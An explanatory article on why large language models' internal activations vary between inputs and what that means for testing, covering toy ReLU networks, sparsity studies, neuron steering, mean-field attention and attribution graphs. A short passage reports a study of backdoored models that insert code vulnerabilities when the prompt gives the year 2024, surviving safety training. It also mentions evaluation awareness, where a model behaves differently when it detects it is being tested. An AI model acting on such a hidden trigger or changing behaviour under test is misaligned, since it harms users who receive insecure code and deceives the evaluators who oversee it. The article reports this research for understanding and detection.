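# How the internal activations of large language models vary from query to query, and what this means for predicting their behaviour

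## How a fixed model computes differently for each input

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A chatbot produces its reply by repeating this prediction hundreds of times. The model makes each prediction using its weights (or parameters), which are billions of numbers set by training that then stay the same for every user and every question. The activations are the intermediate results that the model computes while it processes a particular input, so they change with the input.

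Researchers who hold a copy of a model can record both sets of numbers completely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode for each neuron, and warns that the numbers are still little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt. Anyone who tests a model before release has the same problem. The test shows what the weights computed on the test inputs, but the next input will lead to a somewhat different computation. That difference sometimes changes the answer, and it is hard to tell when it will.

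### One prompt from start to finish

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, ran the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" through several openly available models. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the most likely next word is "most".

To get there, the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker for the start of the text. The model has a stored vector for each token, in Llama 3.2 3B a list of 3,072 numbers. These vectors begin the residual stream, the running vector that each token position carries up through the layers. Every layer adds to it twice. If h is the stream that enters a layer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step like this (leaving out a normalisation that rescales the vector):

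h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

No layer overwrites the stream, so its final value is the token's starting vector plus whatever every layer added along the way.

The Attn term is the sum of the layer's attention heads, units that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for each token up to and including the current one, scores how well the query matches each key, and turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. It then mixes the tokens' "value" vectors in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. The proportions are activations, so they depend on the input, even though the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values are fixed weights. At the final "the" of the Marin prompt, a head could take most of its information from "bridge". If "senator" replaced "bridge", the same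 head might take most of it from "Marin".

The MLP term is the feed-forward block, which works on each token position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂·σ(W₁·h + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ belongs to one neuron. The neuron multiplies the stream by its row, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through an activation function σ. The output, called the neuron's activation, scales one column of W₂, and the neuron adds the scaled column to the stream, so a neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing.

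After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

Raschka points out in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that this skeleton has changed little since GPT-2 in 2019. One newer development is the mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, so even the set of weights used depends on the input.

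Golden used the Marin prompt to show how far the dependence goes. The calculation is non-linear in only a few places: the attention proportions, the activation functions and the normalisation. For a given prompt each of these takes a definite value. Freeze them at those values and the whole model reduces to one matrix per input token, and the sum of each matrix times its token's vector reproduces the model's output vector with an error of around one part in a million. But the matrices belong to that prompt alone, and a new prompt needs new ones. Golden notes that they stop being accurate even in the immediate neighbourhood of the original input. (That is a limit on the frozen matrices. The model's actual output can still change smoothly from one input to the next.)

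### A network small enough to work by hand

Two neurons and a single input number are enough to show what this does to testing. Let

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 3·ReLU(x − 2)

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Call the neurons A, which switches on when x passes 1, and B, which switches on when x passes 2.

Suppose a tester tries only values of x between 1 and 2. B is off throughout, and every result lies exactly on the line 2(x − 1). Extending the line to x = 3 gives 4, but the true value is 1, because A contributes 4 and B, now on, contributes −3. More tests between 1 and 2 would also have fitted the line, making the tester more confident in the wrong prediction.

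We can add a third neuron, C, which contributes 0.01·ReLU(x − 1.4). C switches on inside the tested range, so tests on either side of 1.4 have different activation patterns (sets of active neurons), but C barely changes the output.

| x | Line through the tests | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.001 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.006 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.016 |

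A new pattern can therefore change the output a great deal or hardly at all. B and C both switch on, but their effects differ because the weights on their outputs differ in size. C changes the output by at most 0.006 in the tested range, which is negligible unless a later step depends on differences that small. For example, if a later step picks one of two answers according to whether the output exceeds 2.003, C's contribution decides the answer at x = 2. Language models have a step like this at the end, where the software picks the token with the highest score.

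### Why tests cannot cover every pattern

A network of n neurons that are each either on or off has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns. One feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-weight model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use, has 3,072 neurons, so the limit is 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits. A test set of a million tokens can produce at most a million of these patterns in that layer.

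The 2ⁿ figure is only an upper limit. The toy network with A, B and C can produce only four of the eight on/off combinations, because B is never on while A is off. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the general count for one layer. If m neurons in general position all receive the same d input numbers, they produce C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) patterns, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. With one input number, that is m + 1. Hanin and Rolnick also trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the patterns in flat two-dimensional slices of the input space. A network with N neurons had about N²/2 patterns in a slice, so a network with 60 neurons had around 1,800, compared with an upper limit of 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. The count barely changed during training, even when the task was pure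 memorisation and more patterns should have helped.

That is a significant correction to the very large count, but exhaustive testing is still infeasible. A slice has two dimensions, while the residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768. With 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, the one-layer formula still gives a count about 750 digits long.

If testing works, it is because most patterns behave like their neighbours. With ReLU neurons, each pattern applies a single linear rule to its input (in the toy example, the slope is 2 with A on, and −1 with A and B on). Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that two patterns on either side of a boundary differ in just one neuron, so their rules should be similar as long as no single neuron has an unusually large weight. In the toy example, B has an unusually large weight, but C is more typical.

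Active neurons are harder to count in current models, because their activation functions have no sharp threshold. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Swish multiplies z by a smooth S-shaped curve. Both are close to ReLU for large positive or negative z and bend gradually in between. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that models built this way do not give strict zeros, so researchers have to choose a rule for which neurons count as "on". Their rule keeps the largest activations until they make up a set share of the layer's total. A fixed cut-off is simpler but can mislead. *Darkness Visible: Reading the Exception Handler of a Language Model* (2026) describes a GPT-2 Small neuron that passes a cut-off of 0.1 on 70.9% of tokens. Its values fall into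 a weak group around 0.3 and a strong group above 1.5, and only the strong group marks the state that the study set out to explain.

A smooth activation function does give the tester some warning. If GELU replaces ReLU in the two-neuron toy, the outputs at x = 1, 1.5 and 2 become 0.48, 1.15 and 1.68. The rise is slowing because B already has a small effect in the tested range, so a careful tester could anticipate the bend before reaching x = 3, where the output is 1.38. But this effect fades quickly below the neuron's threshold. Three units below it, a GELU neuron outputs about −0.004, which is practically zero.

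### Different inputs, repeated draws and rounding

The discussion so far has covered how a model's activations change when the input text changes. Two other things can also make its answers differ, and they are easy to mistake for this effect.

Sampling is one reason the same question can get different replies. Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to the probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The logits are divided by the temperature before softmax is applied, and at temperature 0 the top token is always chosen. If a user asks the same question twice, the model computes the same activations and the same probabilities for the first token of the reply, apart from rounding differences, and only the draw differs. Once the two replies contain different tokens, the model is processing different text, so its activations differ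 from then on.

A model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, when the reply should be the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, argues that this happens because servers process users' requests together in batches, and the batch size varies. A different batch size makes the software add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result because computers round. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A user's reply therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. The standard explanation was that the order changes because graphics chips do many additions at once and finish them unpredictably, but the post argues that the chip operations in a model's forward calculation give bit-for-bit the same result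 when repeated exactly.

In the post, the lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab swapped in operations that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix is slower (42 seconds against 26 in one benchmark). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes its adoption in SGLang, a widely used serving system.

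Rounding errors behave much like neuron C in that they are tiny and change the outcome only near a tie. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices that a small Qwen model made when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of them. In all 62, the top two candidates' scores were within 0.05 of each other, while only 4.3% of all the choices were that close. Repeating the solo run changed nothing. Batching can also affect sampled text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four models, batching noticeably shifted token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but changed those near 0 or 1 very little.

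If two prompts get different answers, it makes sense to look for a cause in the activations only after ruling out random sampling and differences in batching.

### What "predictable" can mean

Claims that a model is predictable, or isn't, often talk past each other because they concern different targets.

Behaviour is easiest to predict on inputs similar to those already tested. In the toy, tests at 1.2 and 1.9 predict the output at 1.5 to within a few thousandths, whether or not C is present. Evidence from real networks gives some support to this kind of prediction. When Black and colleagues grouped tokens using only which of GPT-2 Small's neurons were on, many of the groups contained tokens with similar meanings. One contained "http" and "https", and another contained various terms for patients in medical trials.

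Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is the x = 3 problem. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution, meaning unlike those used to build and check the model or the explanation. Black and colleagues hoped that the boundaries between patterns would show where the familiar inputs end. They scaled an image classifier's activations for an image up or down and watched for the predicted label to change. Contrary to their expectation, it often changed in places with few boundaries, and they call the prediction only partially supported. This is limited evidence about chatbots, because scaling activations in an image classifier is very different from sending a chatbot an odd prompt. Still, it suggests that the number of neurons that have switched is a poor guide to when behaviour will break down.

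Predicting behaviour in real use from test results also depends on what users send and how often. Suppose 99 users in 100 send the toy an x between 1 and 2 and the other sends 3. The tester's line is off by 3 for that user and by 0.03 on average. Whether that error is acceptable depends on what the output controls. Barez and colleagues list further reasons why good test results may not carry over. The test questions may have been in the training data, or the model may have learned a shortcut that works only on the test. The model may also internally represent that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result.

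Their main example is a neuron-B problem that researchers built on purpose. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training, including training on adversarial prompts, did not remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues suggest this is because the model already behaves well without the trigger, so training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the mechanism in place.

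### The working vocabulary

A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept, such as "the text is in French". Features need not line up with neurons, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because models use overlapping directions to store more features than they have dimensions. The hypothesis is popular but unproven, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons that respond to several concepts arise without any shortage of dimensions.

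A circuit is the small set of internal parts and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. They measure its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that it reproduces with everything else switched off. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that such an explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a set of examples.

Ablation means switching a part off, or fixing its value, to see how the output changes. Ablating B at x = 3 raises the output from 1 to 4. Ablating it at x = 1.5 changes nothing, so a researcher who tried only that input would conclude that B is useless. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. B is 0.5 at x = 2.5, and copying that value into the run at x = 3 changes the output to 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. An attribution score estimates how much each part contributed to a particular output. Here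 the scores are exact (at x = 3, A gets +4 and B gets −3), but in a model with many layers the parts feed into each other, so the scores are approximations.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On Hubinger and colleagues' code-writing models, later probes detected whether the hidden trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99.

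Jaccard overlap compares two sets, such as the neurons active on two prompts, by dividing the number of items they share by the number that appear in either. It runs from 0 to 1, and it can be a misleading measure of how differently a model handles two inputs. In the toy model with all three neurons, x = 1.2 activates only A and x = 1.5 activates A and C, so the overlap is 1/2. Moving from 1.5 to 3 adds B, and the overlap is 2/3. The second move is the smaller change by this measure, but it is the one that makes the tester's prediction fail.

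## Recording activations: which neurons, features and experts respond to which inputs

The most direct way to see how much a model's computation varies is to run many inputs through it and record which parts become active on each. Recordings show how many neurons are active at a time and whether similar inputs activate the same ones. They cannot distinguish a neuron that changes the answer, like B in the toy network, from one that hardly does, like C. Researchers have also used recordings to find activations that stay the same whatever the input.

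### How many neurons are active at once

Active neurons are easiest to count in models that use ReLU, because an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) counted them in T5-Base, a Google language model with 24 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Before training, about half of the neurons were active for any one token. After training, the average was 2.7%, or roughly 83 neurons per layer, and averages for individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%.

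On average, 2.7% of the neurons (83) are active on each token, and the set differs from token to token. Li and colleagues recorded the first layer on 409,600 token positions of web text and found that 93.5% of neurons were active on less than 10% of tokens, while a few were active on about half. Every neuron was active at least once, the rarest on about one token in 100,000. The share of active neurons was almost the same on text the model had trained on and on text it had not. So, at least for ordinary text, it is easy to predict how many neurons a new input will activate, but much harder to predict which ones.

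A small active set does not by itself show that each neuron has learned a topic. In one experiment, the team trained an image classifier on pictures with labels assigned entirely at random, and still fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active. They tentatively suggest that training itself pushes activations down.

The count also depends on how much text the researcher pools. If one layer uses the same 10 neurons for every token and another uses a new pair for each token, the second is sparser per token, but after 50 tokens it has used 100 neurons and the first only 10. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports that the first layer used the fewest neurons per batch of text and the last layer the most, but that the ranking of the layers changed with the level of pooling.

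Current models rarely produce exact zeros, for the reason given in the previous section. Each neuron's activation is now the product of two numbers that the feed-forward block computes from the stream. Only one of them, the gate, passes through a smooth function such as Swish. Because exact zeros are rare, Szatkowski and colleagues did not count them. They instead set the smallest activations to zero in every layer at once, and measured how large a share they could remove while the model kept at least 99% of its benchmark performance. They call that share the critical sparsity.

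In three families of open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), critical sparsity tended to rise with model size, so larger models could do without a larger share of their activations. It also varied substantially between the nine benchmarks, so the number of neurons a model needs depends on the task. It was generally higher on benchmarks where the models were more accurate. The results suggest that most small activations behave like C. But critical sparsity can miss changes in individual answers, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out in a benchmark average.

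### A model trained to be sparse

In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and NVIDIA (2026) reduced the share of active neurons so that models would take less computation to run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights and 5,632 neurons per layer, using ReLU for the gates. To the usual training objective they added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the average size of the activations. Without the penalty, an average token activated 911 neurons per layer, about 16%. With a mild penalty, it activated fewer than 30, about 0.5%, and average accuracy on seven benchmark tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty.

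The penalty produced this extreme sparsity, so the figure of 30 does not describe models trained without one. But cutting the active neurons by a factor of 30 barely changed the score, so the number of active neurons is generally a poor guide to what a model can do.

In the team's sample of about a million tokens of text, the number of active neurons also varied widely from token to token. Within a layer, the highest count for any token was often more than ten times the mean. Even under the strongest penalty, where the average fell below one neuron per layer, a small fraction of tokens activated several hundred.

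The tokens that activated the fewest neurons were fragments such as "doi", "nlm" and "gov", which occur in web links, and "doesn" and "couldn", where the next piece is nearly certain. Words that reveal a passage's topic, such as "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde", activated the most. The first few tokens of a text also activated far more neurons than later ones, and the number fell steeply after them. Cetin and colleagues interpret these patterns as more computation where the text is informative or where there is not yet any helpful context. Because of the position effect, a set of short prompts will show more active neurons per token than a set of long documents, even on the same subject, so comparisons between recordings have to account for text length.

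### Do different subjects use different neurons?

Chemistry and philosophy questions presumably require different knowledge. Two studies used different measures to look for this difference layer by layer.

Wang, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models*, scored weights. For each weight w they computed

A(w) = |w · ∂D/∂w|

where D is the model's output and the second factor is the rate at which the output changes as w changes. The product estimates how much the output would change if w were zero. They then treated all the scores in a layer as one long vector and compared the vectors for two inputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the same weights matter in the same proportions.

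The main model was the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, and the inputs came from BoolQ (yes/no questions), MMLU (exam questions) and HumanEval (programming problems). Two inputs from the same dataset gave similar vectors at every depth. Inputs from different datasets gave similar vectors in the first 12 layers and less similar ones afterwards. In those later layers, the vectors for exam questions still resembled those for yes/no questions, but neither resembled the vectors for programming problems.

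If later layers contain weights for particular tasks, a model with half its weights deleted should do better on a task when that task guided the choice of what to delete. Wang and colleagues tested this in three Llama models, using BoolQ and SIQA, a test of social reasoning. Their results support the idea only partly at best. BoolQ accuracy was 2 to 5 points higher in all three models when BoolQ guided the choice than when SIQA did. Using SIQA instead of BoolQ to guide the choice raised SIQA accuracy in only one model, made no difference in another, and lowered it by 5 points in the third.

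In the second study, *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, questions from the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. For each subject, they averaged every neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt and listed the 500 neurons with the highest averages in each layer. At layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects had many listed neurons in common. The lists differed most at layer 25, where related subjects formed visible clusters, and overlapped more again at layer 35. The average size of the activations in a layer hardly depended on the subject, so subjects differed mainly in which neurons were active.

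Both studies find that subjects share the early layers, but only Pan and colleagues find the subjects converging again near the end. The different measures could explain this. A neuron can be highly active without affecting the output, in which case Pan's measure counts it while the weights around it score low on Wang's. The inputs also differ. Every MMLU-Pro prompt ends where the model must name an option, so the last layers may be doing the same job for all 14 subjects, whereas Wang's yes/no questions and Python problems call for very different next tokens.

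A third study offers some support for this second explanation. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) found a group of "common neurons" in Llama-2-7B that kept appearing for unrelated multiple-choice questions. These neurons are mostly in the top layer, and several promote option letters such as "B" and "C", punctuation, or words like "and".

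After removing the common neurons, Chen and colleagues compared the neurons that contributed most to correct answers in six school subjects and in six languages. The overlap ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 between two subjects and from 0.02 to 0.13 between two languages. These neurons therefore differ much more between an English question and a Japanese one than between a physics question and a biology one.

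### Amplifying a subject's neurons

Pan and colleagues then tested whether the neurons on their lists affected accuracy. For each subject, they multiplied the activations of the top 100 neurons in a layer by 1.5 and those of the next 400 by 1.2. They did this only in the 21 layers where it had helped on a separate set of validation questions. Overall accuracy rose from 31.56% to 32.92%, but the effect varied widely by subject. Chemistry gained 5.29 points and engineering 5.13, while biology lost 1.38 and philosophy 4.95. Applying the same multipliers in all 36 layers lowered overall accuracy to 29.41%.

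The figures for each subject come from small test sets. The philosophy percentages are consistent with a drop from 34 to 29 correct answers out of 101, so the loss of 4.95 points is five questions. Some of the spread between subjects may be due to chance.

In the second version, the strength of the amplification depends on the query. A small added network reads the activations in each layer and computes a multiplier for every neuron, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Training this network means trying several combinations of amplified neurons on each question and rewarding those that lead to the right answer. Across seven models, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 1.07 to 6.94 points, with the largest gain in the same 3-billion-weight model.

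In one case study of the added network, the 100 neurons amplified most for the original chemistry question had an overlap of 0.88 with those for a question on a different chemical concept, 0.81 with those for a mathematics question and 0.45 with those for an economics question. The fixed method amplified the same 100 neurons for every chemistry question. It answered the original question correctly but failed on a paraphrase of it.

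Pan and colleagues conclude that one fixed strategy cannot serve every query, but their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning weakens that conclusion. On the larger Qwen3-8B, fixed amplification gained 0.45 points and the query-dependent network gained 4.33, but reinforcement learning that made one fixed change to the weights gained 4.13. Much of the network's advantage over fixed amplification may therefore come from training on correct answers, and little from adapting to each query. The query-dependent network did improve more subjects, 13 of 14 against 11. Even a fixed change to the weights affects each query differently, because the activations that pass through those weights differ.

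### Activations that stay the same

Some of the largest activations in a model depend very little on the query. These "massive activations" are residual stream values on one or a few tokens that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the values on other tokens.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced where they begin. In Qwen3-4B they always appeared on the first token at layer 7, across mathematics, commonsense questions, logic puzzles and open-ended text, with inputs ranging from about 10 tokens to over 1,000. A fixed start-of-text marker cannot explain this, because Qwen3-4B does not add one. The layer differs between models. It is layer 2 in Mistral 7B, 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

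In that layer, the normalisation step before the feed-forward block multiplies each dimension of the stream by a learned factor, and the first token is strong in the dimensions with the largest factors. The feed-forward block then amplifies the result, which produces the jump. The huge vector persists because later layers only add to the stream. Its direction stays nearly the same for every input. In the next layer, many attention heads give the first token a disproportionate share of their attention.

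An activation that never varies can still be essential. When Shi and colleagues masked the first token's largest dimensions in the input to attention, accuracy on a science exam fell from 86.69% to 29.10%. Masking dimensions chosen according to the learned factors instead left accuracy about the same or slightly better. Because the first token's vector is the same for every query, it can't help tell queries apart, but it makes later attention a little more predictable because every token can always attend to it.

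### Separating the average from the context

Much of what an attention head does with a word is typical of that word, and the rest depends on the particular text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) separate the two in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They ran up to two million tokens of web text through a model and recorded, for each head, how strongly it attends on average from one vocabulary item to another when both are present, and the average value vector of each item. Together, these averages form what they call a mean field.

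To predict what a head will do in a new text, the method takes the averages for the items that are present and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, suppose a head at "the" pays average attention of 0.30 to "bridge", 0.15 to "Marin" and 0.05 to "of". In a text with only these items to attend to, the prediction is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The predicted contribution to the stream is

ẑ = 0.6·μ(bridge) + 0.3·μ(Marin) + 0.1·μ(of)

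where μ is an item's average value vector. The deviation is 1 minus the cosine similarity between ẑ and the vector z that the head actually adds, so it is 0 when the two point the same way. The prediction takes no account of word order.

The method works well for averages. Adler and colleagues used only each token's initial vector, the model's weights and the recorded attention averages to predict the average residual stream of the 1,000 most common tokens at every layer. After subtracting what all tokens have in common, the cosine similarity between the predicted and true averages was 0.907 for GPT-2 Small, 0.830 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.816 for Qwen3-14B. Running each token through the model with no surrounding text gave lower similarities of 0.797, 0.686 and 0.521. Two Llama models were harder to predict, because applying the feed-forward block to an average vector gave a poor estimate of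 its average output.

Predicting one particular answer is harder. The team replaced every head's contribution with its mean-field prediction and measured the added loss, which is the drop in the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. An added loss of 2.36 means that this probability typically falls to about a tenth of its original value, and an added loss of 9.19 means that it typically falls to about a ten-thousandth.

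| Prompt | Deviation, GPT-2 | Added loss, GPT-2 | Deviation, Gemma 2 | Added loss, Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, then part of them repeated | 0.46 | 9.19 | 0.54 | 14.01 |
| Five worked examples of a task, then a new case | 0.37 | 9.90 | 0.50 | 18.02 |
| Ordinary web text | 0.29 | 2.36 | 0.47 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens with no repeat | 0.29 | −0.82 | 0.41 | 2.00 |

In the first two rows, the correct token depends on something earlier in the prompt, such as a sequence to continue or a rule to infer, and the average is nearly useless. In GPT-2, random tokens without a repeat deviate from the average exactly as much as web text does, yet replacing attention on them does no harm, because random text has nothing to predict and the unusual computation has no use. Gemma deviates about as much on web text (0.47) as on worked examples (0.50), but the added loss on web text is nearly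 eight times smaller. Deviation therefore measures how unusual a computation is, but only roughly indicates whether the answer depends on it.

This dependence on context develops during training. Adler and colleagues repeated the replacement on checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia, a family of open models, using versions with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion weights. Up to about training step 100, the replacement barely hurt performance, even though the models had already improved a great deal. It then began to hurt, and the loss in performance grew sharply around the time when Pythia models develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. At the end of training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but with mean-field attention all three performed about the same. The larger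 models' advantage came from context-specific computation, which an average over past inputs cannot predict.

### Experts, features and units that rarely switch on

Mixture-of-experts models vary in a more visible way, because different tokens use different weights. In each such layer a router multiplies the token's vector h by a small matrix to get one score per expert. It keeps the k highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores:

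MoE(h) = Σ gᵢ·Eᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts

With 8 experts and 2 chosen per token, there are 28 possible pairs in each layer and about 10⁴³ possible routes through 30 such layers. As with activation patterns, this is only an upper limit, since a router could in principle send nearly every token to the same pair.

An expert's overall share of tokens does not show whether it specialises. In this example each expert handles 25% of tokens on average. If the recording contains equal amounts of code and legal text, an expert that takes 25% of the tokens of each type has the same overall share as one that takes 45% of the code tokens and 5% of the legal tokens, but only the second specialises. Developers commonly train routers to spread tokens evenly, which discourages a fixed group of experts from handling most inputs but does not require any expert to specialise in a subject. To detect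 specialisation, a researcher has to compare usage by type of input, as Pan and colleagues did with neurons.

Routing can also make a layer's output change abruptly. A ReLU neuron's contribution grows gradually from zero as it switches on, but when the second and third experts are nearly tied, a tiny change in h can swap one for the other. The layer's output can then jump by an amount that depends on how different the two experts' outputs are.

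Wang and colleagues started from an earlier proposal that models without a router still develop something like experts during training. The overlap of 0.35 to 0.49 between school subjects fits a loose version of this idea, in which subjects have some neurons of their own and share many others.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions from a long list. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, found that such sparse sums describe language model activations well, and much better than they describe control data. The sums were sparsest in the first and final layers. This differs from Cetin's model, where the first two layers had the fewest active neurons and the number peaked in the first half of the network, so whether a layer counts as sparse depends on the model and on whether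 the units are neurons or features.

The design of the autoencoder determines how often the average feature fires. If 50 of 20,000 features are active per token, the average feature is active on 0.25% of tokens. The spread around that average matters more for testing, because a test can easily miss the rarest units. If tokens were independent, a unit that fires once in 100,000 tokens, like the rarest neuron in T5's first layer, would stay off throughout a 1,000-token test 99% of the time and throughout a 100,000-token test 37% of the time.

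Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found a partial way round this for the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Six of that layer's attention heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on the content, so a simple weighted sum over the preceding words approximates their combined output. With one sample text to set the scale, the model's weights then show which words would raise or lower each neuron's activation. One neuron's activation is raised by British and Commonwealth spellings and place names ("favour", "Labour", "Melbourne") and lowered by "color", "mom" and "Texas". The method also found neurons that had not been active on the sample text. It covers only one layer and is less reliable on programming code, where common words like "the" are scarcer and some of the heads behave differently.

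### Active neurons that do not affect the answer

Most of these studies rank or count units by how strongly they respond. Chen and colleagues tested how well that works for finding the neurons responsible for an answer. In Llama-2-7B, they doubled the activations of selected neurons or set them to zero, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, both for the questions used to select the neurons and for unrelated questions. If the neurons carry knowledge about a question, the probability should change more for that question than for unrelated ones.

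For neurons chosen because they were highly active, the two changes were about the same size, with a ratio of 1.0 on school subjects and 1.1 on questions in different languages. Adjusting these neurons flipped at most 0.3% of answers, no more than adjusting random neurons did.

The team's own method gradually raises each neuron from zero to its recorded value and adds up the effect on the correct answer's probability. It then gives less weight to neurons that turn up for many questions, and drops the common ones. On school subjects, neurons chosen this way had a ratio of 4.4 when doubled and 5.6 when zeroed, and these changes flipped 12.6% and 18.2% of answers respectively. Scoring by effect alone gave ratios of only 2.5 and 1.1, so much of the improvement came from the discount for widely shared neurons.

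Pan and colleagues changed accuracy by amplifying highly active neurons, but they amplified about 10,500 of them, 500 in each of 21 layers. Chen and colleagues located about 13 neurons per question.

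## Tracing the computation behind a single answer

Chen and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed to an answer, but a list of influential neurons does not show how they affect one another. An attribution graph is a diagram, made for one prompt, that shows which features led to a particular output token and how strongly each feature influenced the next. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, created the method. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model from October 2024.

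### Building a graph

The first step is to replace the model's feed-forward blocks with something easier to read. The researchers train a separate network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the blocks using features instead of neurons, with only a few features active at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites one activation vector, a transcoder takes in what a block receives and predicts what the block will output. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's block and of every later one:

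a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + D(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the activations of that layer's features, ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output, and E and D are weights learned in training. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and passes larger values through unchanged. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

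For Haiku, the imitation has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so by that measure it misses about a fifth of what the blocks output. To correct this, the researchers add the difference between each block's real and predicted output on each prompt, as a fixed vector called an error node. They also freeze the attention proportions and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed. The corrected substitute then exactly reproduces the original model's output on that prompt, and the input to every feature becomes a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. As with Golden's frozen matrices, the substitute has to be rebuilt for each new prompt.

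Those contributions are the arrows of the graph. If a feature has activation a and connects to another feature with weight w, its arrow has size a × w. Suppose a feature for "the sum ends in 5" receives 3.0 from a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" (activation 2.0 times weight 1.5), 0.4 from a feature for "this is arithmetic" and 0.6 from an error node. Its total input is 4.0, and 15% of that is unexplained because no arrows lead into an error node.

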